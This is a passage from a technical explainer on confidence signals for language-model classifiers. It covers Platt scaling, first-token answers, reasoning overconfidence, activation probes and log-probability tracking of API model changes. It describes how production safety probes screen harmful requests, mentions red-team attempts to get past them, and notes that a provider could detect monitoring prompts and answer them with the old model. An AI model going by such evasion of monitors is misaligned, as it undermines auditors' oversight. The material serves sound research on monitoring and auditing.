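A score is calibrated if, among comments that score 0.75, about 75% are toxic. Removing a preference for one label doesn't guarantee this, and Zhao and colleagues note that the "calibration" in their title means something else. The usual remedy is Platt scaling, which needs labelled examples. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) gives the formula as

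p = σ(a·z + b)

Here z is the logarithm of the odds, σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and a and b are fitted to the labelled examples by logistic regression with z as the only input. For the comment that scores 0.75, z = log 3 ≈ 1.10. If the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, the new score is σ(0.35) ≈ 0.59. A value of a below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5, and b corrects a preference for one label. The content-free correction is the special case a = 1 and b = −log 1.5, where the user estimates b from "N/A" instead of fitting it.

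*Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) describes Platt scaling as simple and often effective. But Platt scaling applies the same pair of parameters to every input, so the resulting probabilities can be right on average but too high for short comments and too low for long ones. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore fits a separate pair for each cluster of similar inputs.

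A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. If half of all comments are toxic, a classifier that gives every comment a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a moderator tell which comments are toxic. Cook and Song found a milder case of this. The best-calibrated method overall, which had the model state its confidence on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "completely" confident, was significantly worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

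Platt scaling also can't correct for a badly chosen prompt, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged when a is positive. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. After the bare question, the average score was 0.15 and the correctness AUC was 0.57. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a stated confidence, the average score was 0.73 and the AUC was 0.76. Most of the difference came from the instruction, not from where in the prompt the answer began. These were open-ended questions, not classification tasks, but it would be wise to choose the threshold again after rewording a classification prompt.

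### When the first token is not the answer

Reading the label probabilities at the first position assumes that the model will start with its answer, but a chat model may instead begin with "Sure" or refuse. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the most probable option letter at the first position with the model's written answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the two differed for 51% of questions with Llama 2 7B, 13% with the 70B version, and 9–15% with three models from Mistral. Llama 2 7B's written answers were correct for 41% of questions, and its most probable option letters at the first position were correct for 35%.

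On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66%, partly because the model often refused to answer. Giving an example of the desired format could worsen the mismatch. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C for about 85% of questions with Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers when the prompt changed, except for a model whose first-token and written answers usually agreed.

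A simple partial fix is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the probabilities after it. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) reports that, with Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of MMLU questions for which the most probable next token was a valid letter from 9.5% to 99.3%. Accuracy among the valid letters rose from 63% to 68%, and calibration improved too. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, reached only 41% valid letters even with the prefilled opening. The method also requires an interface that lets users write the start of the reply.

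A high first-token probability can reflect how a model usually starts a response and have little to do with whether its answer will be right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable opening token an average probability of 0.995. When the researchers forced it to begin with much less probable tokens on school mathematics problems, it solved nearly as many of them.

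If the system samples its answers, some will differ from the label with the highest probability. A model with a score of 0.75 for "Yes" will write "No" in a quarter of its yes-or-no answers. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which examines how models choose pronouns for people, derives formulas for this kind of disagreement. Someone building a classifier can use either the probabilities or the written answers, whichever do better on labelled examples, but an auditor of a chatbot whose users see only the text has to check the text.

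### When the model reasons first

When a model writes a chain of reasoning r between the input x and its answer, the overall probability of "Yes" is an average over all the chains it might have written:

P(Yes | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(Yes | x, r)

A single run gives only one term, P(Yes | x, r), of the average over reasoning chains. Suppose that 70% of chains end with a score of 0.99 and the other 30% with 0.01. The average is about 0.70, but any one run gives a score that looks certain. To estimate the average, the user has to run the model many times, and the log-probabilities then add almost nothing to a count of the written answers.

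In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning affects classifiers that must rarely raise a false alarm. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to detect unsafe text and tested it with and without reasoning. For the test with reasoning, they let the model finish reasoning, appended the start of the answer and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". Reasoning improved accuracy. But with the threshold set so that at most 1% of safe texts were flagged, the classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

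The cause was overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of wrong answers. If 3% of safe texts score 0.99, for example, a moderator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms has to set the threshold above 0.99 and will then miss most of the unsafe texts. Chegini and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning after each token to track the score. In one case, the probability of "Unsafe" for a harmless input rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end.

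Reasoning sometimes helps. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was asked to spot answers about COVID-19 that the source text did not support. At the 1% limit, it caught 70.6% of them with reasoning and 26.6% without. It already made few false alarms on this dataset. Averaging the scores from both modes raised recall to 79.2%, and the average usually matched or beat the better mode across the datasets for this task. On one set of chat messages, telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%.

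A similar effect appears when language models grade text. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models score answers from 1 to 9, then either took the most probable score or averaged the scores weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Having GPT-4o write an explanation first cut the spread of its score distribution by more than half, which leaves little for averaging to add. The weighted average from Llama 3.1 8B picked the better answer 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. But some smaller models needed the explanation when comparing two answers directly.

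### Sampling and stated confidence as substitutes

Without log-probabilities, a user can ask the same question several times and count the answers, or ask the model how confident it is.

Counting sampled answers gives coarse scores. Cook and Song drew ten samples per input, so the share of "Yes" answers could take only eleven values. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the difference between two logits and so squares the odds. This turns a score of 0.75 (odds of 3) into 0.90 (odds of 9), which gives a 35% chance that all ten samples will be "Yes". A user who knows the temperature can undo the squaring but can't recover the detail lost by counting.

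Another reason stated confidence is coarse is that models keep choosing the same few numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B state its confidence when classifying film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight different values across the dataset, and chose 95% more than half the time. With so few values, a user has few thresholds to choose from when deciding where the model should abstain. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of reviews would give 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% would mean setting aside 39.7%, because no threshold lies in between.

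They also compared several methods on four classification datasets. The accuracy column shows accuracy averaged over every share of inputs a user might set aside, from none to all.

| Method | Correctness AUC | Average accuracy with abstention | Inputs with one of the five most common values | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.713 | 92% | 1.7 |
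| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 0.683 | 100% | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over four samples | 0.678 | 0.734 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1% | 1.7 |

The method in the last row uses the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written, not only the ones it chose. A model that writes "95" may also have given some probability to "85", and the weighted average takes this into account. Reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews then means setting aside only 28.1% of them. The method needs log-probabilities, so someone who has only text can't use it. The same idea works for reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), confidence computed from digit probabilities had an AUC of 0.84 before training aimed at better calibration and 0.88 after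 it, on tasks like those in the training data.

In this comparison, stated confidence has a higher correctness AUC than the label token's probability, the opposite of what Cook and Song found. Kim and Kang offer a possible explanation. In eight of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing only the text before the answer reversed which signal looked better.

Token probabilities have a clearer advantage when false alarms must be rare. Chegini and colleagues compared both signals for QwQ-32B on nine safety datasets. The table gives the share of unsafe texts caught with at most 1% false alarms.

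| Signal | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The two signals ranked texts similarly overall, but on several datasets stated confidence caught no unsafe texts within the 1% limit on false positives. This happens when the model gives its highest confidence value to more than 1% of safe texts. Any threshold that flags that value exceeds the limit, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

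For reasoning models, the two text-only substitutes, stated confidence and agreement among repeated runs, work better together. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. On mathematics, the AUC for predicting whether an answer was correct was 0.71 for confidence stated once, 0.81 for stated confidence averaged over eight runs, and 0.79 for agreement among eight runs. Combining agreement and stated confidence from just two runs gave 0.84. The combination also did best in science and the humanities, by smaller margins. Each run requires a full chain of reasoning, so using two runs instead of eight cuts computation by about three-quarters.

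## What do hidden states add to a classifier?

Hidden states let a user decide what a classifier measures. Unlike a label-token score, a probe learns its weights from labelled examples and can use any layer. When the training and test questions come from the same dataset, probes usually predict a model's wrong answers better than log-probabilities do. On new datasets, much of that advantage tends to disappear. Probes add very little compute when the model is already computing the hidden states. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built them into systems that screen users' requests.

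### How to train a probe

In the four-token model, the label score depended only on the second hidden number, so the states (2, −1) and (−3, −1) both scored 0.73. A linear probe gives every hidden number a weight of its own:

p = σ(w·h + b)

As in Platt scaling, σ turns the sum into a probability. With weights w = (0.5, −1) and constant b = 0, the probe gives the first state a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.38. If the first number in a hidden state helps tell toxic comments from harmless ones, the probe can use it.

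Suppose the moderator has several thousand comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. The moderator picks a layer, and either one token position or a rule for combining positions, then runs each comment through the model once and saves the hidden states. After setting some comments aside, they fit w and b to the rest by regularised logistic regression, which minimises

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

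where yᵢ is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a harmless one. The sum is large when the probe gives the wrong class a high probability. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The moderator uses half of the comments they set aside to choose the layer and λ, and the other half to measure how well the chosen probe works. Using the same comments for both would make the result look too good. A final test should use comments from another website or a later month, since the probe will meet unfamiliar comments in use.

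The penalty matters because a hidden state has many dimensions. For gpt-oss-120b, the probe has 2,880 weights and a constant. With up to 2,881 comments, some choice of these numbers will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. With 5,762 comments, perfect separation is still possible for half of all coin-toss labellings. A perfect score on the training comments is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned anything. Platt scaling on a label-token score fits only two numbers, which about a hundred labelled comments are enough to estimate fairly well.

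A probe can detect a strong signal even with far fewer labeled examples than dimensions. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) trained a probe on 400 examples, each with 8,192 hidden-state values, and reached an AUC of 0.91 on held-out examples.

One way to check for memorisation is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) did this with probes that read a word's hidden state and predict either its inflection, such as plural or past tense, or its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Probes for inflection were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate on real labels than on random ones. For dictionary forms the difference was close to zero, even though accuracy in the early layers was 80–100%, so most of that accuracy probably came from memorising words. Small neural networks were slightly more accurate than linear probes on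 dictionary forms, but they did worse on this check.

### Which layer, and which tokens?

A grey-box interface may expose only the last-layer hidden state. For a linear probe at one position, that state adds nothing to a full list of log-probabilities. Any additional information has to come from earlier layers or other tokens.

Earlier layers add more for some properties than for others. Li and Subramani probed every layer of 25 models. In English, linear probes predicted inflection with about 90–100% accuracy at all depths. Accuracy for dictionary forms fell in later layers, most of all in Turkish, where it dropped from 95% to 25%.

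For more abstract properties, researchers often find the best layers in the middle or upper part of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers of Llama 3.3 70B and chose layer 31 of 80. Hussain and Kantarcioglu detected hallucinations (fluent but false answers) with an AUC of 0.74 at 20% of the model's depth and 0.90 at 85%. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also points to the middle layers, in models that store their weights at reduced precision.

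The last layer may be good enough for many tasks. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic) found that probes for dangerous requests stayed accurate up to the final layer. A user with only the last layer probably loses little when classifying the subject of a request, but loses more when looking for details that don't affect the next token.

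A classifier with access to every layer can combine them instead of relying on one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave a probe the concatenated hidden states from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set, and using fewer layers always gave a worse result. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a smaller benefit, with four layers together raising the AUC by 0.017 over the best single layer.

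A probe for a whole text also needs a rule for combining token scores. The simplest is to average them, but a long text can then hide a short toxic passage. If a probe gives each of the ten tokens in a toxic sentence a score of 8 and every other token −1, the average is 0.8 in a 50-token comment, which the probe flags, but −0.91 in a 1,000-token discussion, which it misses. Taking the highest token score finds the sentence in both cases, but a single high-scoring token can then cause a false alarm in a long harmless discussion. A compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest window average. A moving average works similarly. Each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the highest value becomes the score of the text.

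An attention probe learns how much weight each token should get:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

The list v scores token j for the property, and the list q determines how much that score counts. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, attention probes were among the best and probes on the last token alone were consistently poor. They suggest this is because the judgement often depends on the whole conversation.

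A user whose interface returns only the final state can partly overcome this limitation by ending the prompt with a question about the text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues asked whether the text contained harmful biological information, then probed the last token. This worked about as well as a moving average over all the tokens, because the question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token. The moderator's "Is this comment toxic?" should have the same effect.

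White-box access also provides gradients, but these seem to matter little for classification. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared ways of finding a direction that represents a chosen concept, using 15 tasks and ten models. Directions computed from hidden states were best at detecting the concept, while those computed from gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour.

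### Screening requests at low cost

A model already computes its hidden states as it runs, so the company running it only needs to add the computation for reading them. Reading all 36 layers of gpt-oss with a linear probe takes about 207,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Companies therefore tend to use probes as a first filter and send only doubtful cases to a larger model.

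McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and mental-health posts. The mean AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the probes used roughly a millionth of the compute. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language model. The probe also flagged a harmless question about a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency".

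Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved the probe, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted language model. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. However, people who checked the labels by hand mostly agreed with them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because legitimate security work involves very similar requests. The paper compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. The weighted error in the table counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

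| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Attention probe with sliding window | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
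| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.18% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The sliding-window probe trained only on short prompts solves most of the problem with long ones. Training on long prompts gives a slightly lower error but costs 22 times as much. Another variant of the sliding-window probe had an error of 2.50%. Flash and Pro have lower errors in the paper's table, although Kramár and colleagues write that this variant outperforms all the language models.

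They selected the sliding-window probe in the fourth row for further tests. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than using either alone, though these estimates are very uncertain. The probe on its own was over 10,000 times cheaper than a language model. Google has since used lessons from this work to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini.

Anthropic's first study of this kind dealt with requests for help in making biological weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. Their moving-average probe, which added around 0.1% to the compute needed to run the main model, did better than a separate classifier that would add 2%, but not as well as one that would add 9%. These percentages are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. They also retrained just the last layer of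 the main model as a classifier. This added about 4% and performed about as well as a separate classifier that would add 25%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later trained probes to score a conversation while the model is still writing. Their labels applied to whole conversations, so a standard loss function would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation. To avoid this, they averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm.

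In the system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe reads all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The system ran on real traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous classifiers. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness.

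Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original system's 0.38%. But the paper also gives rates of 0.073% for the previous generation on production traffic and 0.036% for a two-stage system without a probe. The probe's clearest benefit is reduced computation, since the two-stage system without it needed eight times as much.

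### Do hidden states predict errors better than log-probabilities?

Anyone can judge whether a text is toxic by reading it, but a model's wrong answers are harder to spot from outside, and researchers have tried to predict them with every level of access. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested which signals separated right answers from wrong ones when models answered questions freely. The choice of token mattered a great deal. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful hidden state is at the end of "Hartford", not at the end of the sentence.

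The table shows AUCs for two of their models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), pronouns in sentences about occupations (WinoBias) and mathematics.

| Signal | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the whole response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit in the answer itself | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
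| Model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the last token of the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The best probe scores highest in every column, but its lead varies widely. For Llama on TriviaQA, it is only 0.04 ahead of the best logit score. The probe also has an advantage unrelated to access, because Orgad and colleagues trained it on labelled answers from the same dataset, while the logit scores used no labels.

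Hussain and Kantarcioglu make a fairer comparison because they also trained a classifier on statistics of the log-probabilities, such as the mean, minimum and variance. These are their AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Signal | Trained on labels? | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | no | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Contradictions among ten sampled answers | no | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
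| Classifier on log-probability statistics | yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Probe on one layer | yes | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, the probe scores 0.35 higher than the average log-probability. Training a classifier on the log-probabilities closes more than half of that gap. On RAGTruth, where the model has to answer from supplied documents, no method in the table does much better than chance.

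Even these figures may overstate the probe's performance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also computed a score from the wording of the correct and false answers alone, without using a language model. On HaluEval, a popular benchmark, this score had an AUC of 0.98, so a detector could do very well there without learning anything about the model's knowledge. Another of their probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. For HaluBench, they report the wording score as 0.77 in one place and about chance in another, so it is unclear how much of the probe's 0.91 comes from wording.

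Sampled agreement did badly in that comparison, but it can do much better on short factual questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement by sampling several answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating how spread out the groups are. It compares this with a probe that reads the prompt's hidden state and predicts whether the answer will be correct. On TriviaQA, sampling was better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral 8B (0.82 against 0.75), the probe was better for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied at 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B.

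Agreement between sampled answers can't reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Qwen3 4B did this often, and the probe could still tell many of those errors from correct answers. A logistic regression on the sampling and probe scores generally worked better than either score alone. Combining them matters most when a system must keep its error rate low by declining to answer some questions. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, neither sampled agreement nor log-probabilities could bring the error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly all of them. Adding the probe lowered that limit. The probe did not reliably improve on sampling for a set of harder medical questions, which was the main exception.

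*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, with 16 detection methods run on 17 datasets using the same prompts and labelling procedure. The datasets cover questions, summaries, code and the use of software tools. Access to hidden states raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee an improvement, and the ranking of methods changed with the task and the model. Collecting the signals, for example by generating extra answers, often took most of the computation needed for detection.

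Probes that detect errors also transfer poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat the best logit score, which needs no training. The exceptions were mainly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The measure was generous, because it counted a probe as a success even if it consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones.

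Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a similar failure with a probe trained on TruthfulQA, which had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.59 on five other datasets. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in the same test the probe scored only 0.60 on TruthfulQA itself, compared with 0.73 in their main results.

The probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained to detect high-stakes conversations transferred much better, from synthetic conversations to real ones. A likely reason is that the text itself contains the evidence of high stakes, so the model can represent it similarly across datasets. Evidence that an answer is wrong may take a different form for a forgotten date than for an arithmetic mistake, and the hidden states of a model that has learned a falsehood may contain no sign of the error.

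## Can log-probabilities show that the model behind an API has changed?

Log-probabilities can show that the model behind an API has changed. A user who sends the API the letter "x" every hour and records the log-probabilities of the first output token can detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, for about 14 cents a year. A newer method does nearly as well using only the sampled text, so change detection is now a weaker argument for grey-box access than it was in 2025. Neither method shows what changed or whether the change matters.

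### Comparing two samples

The results of an audit of a commercial model in March still apply in June only if the API is serving the same model. By then the provider may have fine-tuned the model, edited its system prompt or moved to a quantized version (which stores the weights at lower precision to save money) without changing the model's name.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the question of whether a model has changed as a two-sample test. The auditor collects outputs in March and again in June, drawn from distributions P and Q respectively. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the auditor rejects it if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. The same test can compare an API with a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to serve.

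Their own version uses only text. It takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The statistic is

k(P, P) + k(Q, Q) − 2k(P, Q)

where k(P, Q) is the average number of matching positions between an answer from P and an answer from Q. If the distributions are equal, so are the three averages, and the result is zero apart from sampling error. Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantized models and on models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a 5% false alarm rate, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a real change about three times in four.

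In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints for Llama models (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but checking hundreds of endpoints every hour at that price would be expensive.

### Tracking a single token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made frequent checks affordable by asking for one token of output and reading its log-probabilities. Their method, logprob tracking, sends the prompt "x" several times in each period. If a token is missing from one request's list of top tokens but present in others, the method fills the gap with the lowest value on that list. It then averages each token's log-probability within each period and computes

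S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the two averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. Here is an invented example with two tokens and three requests per period.

| | March | June | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.57, −0.60, −0.63 | 0.10 |
| Token B | −1.18, −1.20, −1.22 | −1.11, −1.14, −1.17 | 0.06 |

S is the average of the last column, 0.08. A permutation test checks whether that is large by splitting the six requests into two groups of three in every possible way and recomputing S each time. Of the 20 possible groupings, only the true one and the same grouping with the periods swapped give a value as high as 0.08. The p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, which is weak evidence that the model changed. With ten requests per period there are 184,756 groupings, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.00001.

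Log-probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so the auditor can't simply check whether the numbers are identical. Random sampling doesn't cause this, because log-probabilities are computed before a token is sampled. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which matters because the results are rounded. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Successive requests may also run on different types of hardware. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around a steady average.

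An arbitrary prompt works because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which shifts the logits even for unrelated text. Gao and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. For logprob tracking, prompts of up to 33 tokens improved the AUC by only about one percentage point over the single-letter prompt "x".

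### How small a change can it detect?

To compare methods, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps on real conversations, one per step. Others are missing some weights or contain random noise. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic from other users to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server. Each test compared ten samples per prompt from the original model with ten from an altered one.

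| Method | What it compares | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | accuracy on each multiple-choice question | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The costs are calculated from GPT-4.1's prices for a user who sends each prompt once an hour, so collecting ten samples takes ten hours.

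The average AUC covers both drastic and tiny changes, and logprob tracking has its largest advantage on the tiny ones. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was missing, the smallest fraction in the benchmark. The algebra questions reached 0.9 only when one weight in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when one in two was missing.

All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small additional matrices. This is probably because LoRA changes the weights much less. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, one step of ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights about 3,000 times as much as one step of LoRA.

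### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They had no record of when the models changed, so they set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They compared each run of 24 requests with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The live system was therefore far less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest, and probably missed many small changes.

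Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the provider to keep serving the published weights. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

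The method requires log-probabilities, and about a quarter of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompt and answer it with the old model, or refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. If a provider changes a model only so that its answers end sooner, the first token's log-probabilities may not change.

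### Detecting changes from text alone

Estimating log-probabilities by sampling takes a great many queries, but monitoring only requires detecting that they have changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. They call the method Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

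Consider two tokens whose logits differ by g. At temperature T, the model picks the first with probability

p = σ(g/T)

with σ as in Platt scaling. Suppose a change to the model raises g by 0.01. The table shows p before and after the change, for a tie and for a gap of 1.

| Temperature | Tie (g = 0) | Gap (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 → 0.502 | 0.731 → 0.733 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 → 0.525 | 0.99995 → 0.99996 |
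| 0.01 | 0.500 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

With a tie, the standard error falls to the size of the shift after about 40,000 samples at temperature 1, but after only about five at temperature 0.01.

The statistical information that one sample gives about a small change in g is p(1 − p)/T². For a tie, this equals 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. For any fixed nonzero gap, 1 − p shrinks roughly as exp(−g/T), much faster than T² does, so the information approaches zero. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a full vocabulary and small weight changes in almost any direction.

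Computers round logits, which makes some of them exactly equal, although such ties would be infinitely rare if logits could be any real number. Fluctuations between requests can also reverse a near-tie. A border input therefore produces different tokens on different requests even at temperature zero (greedy decoding).

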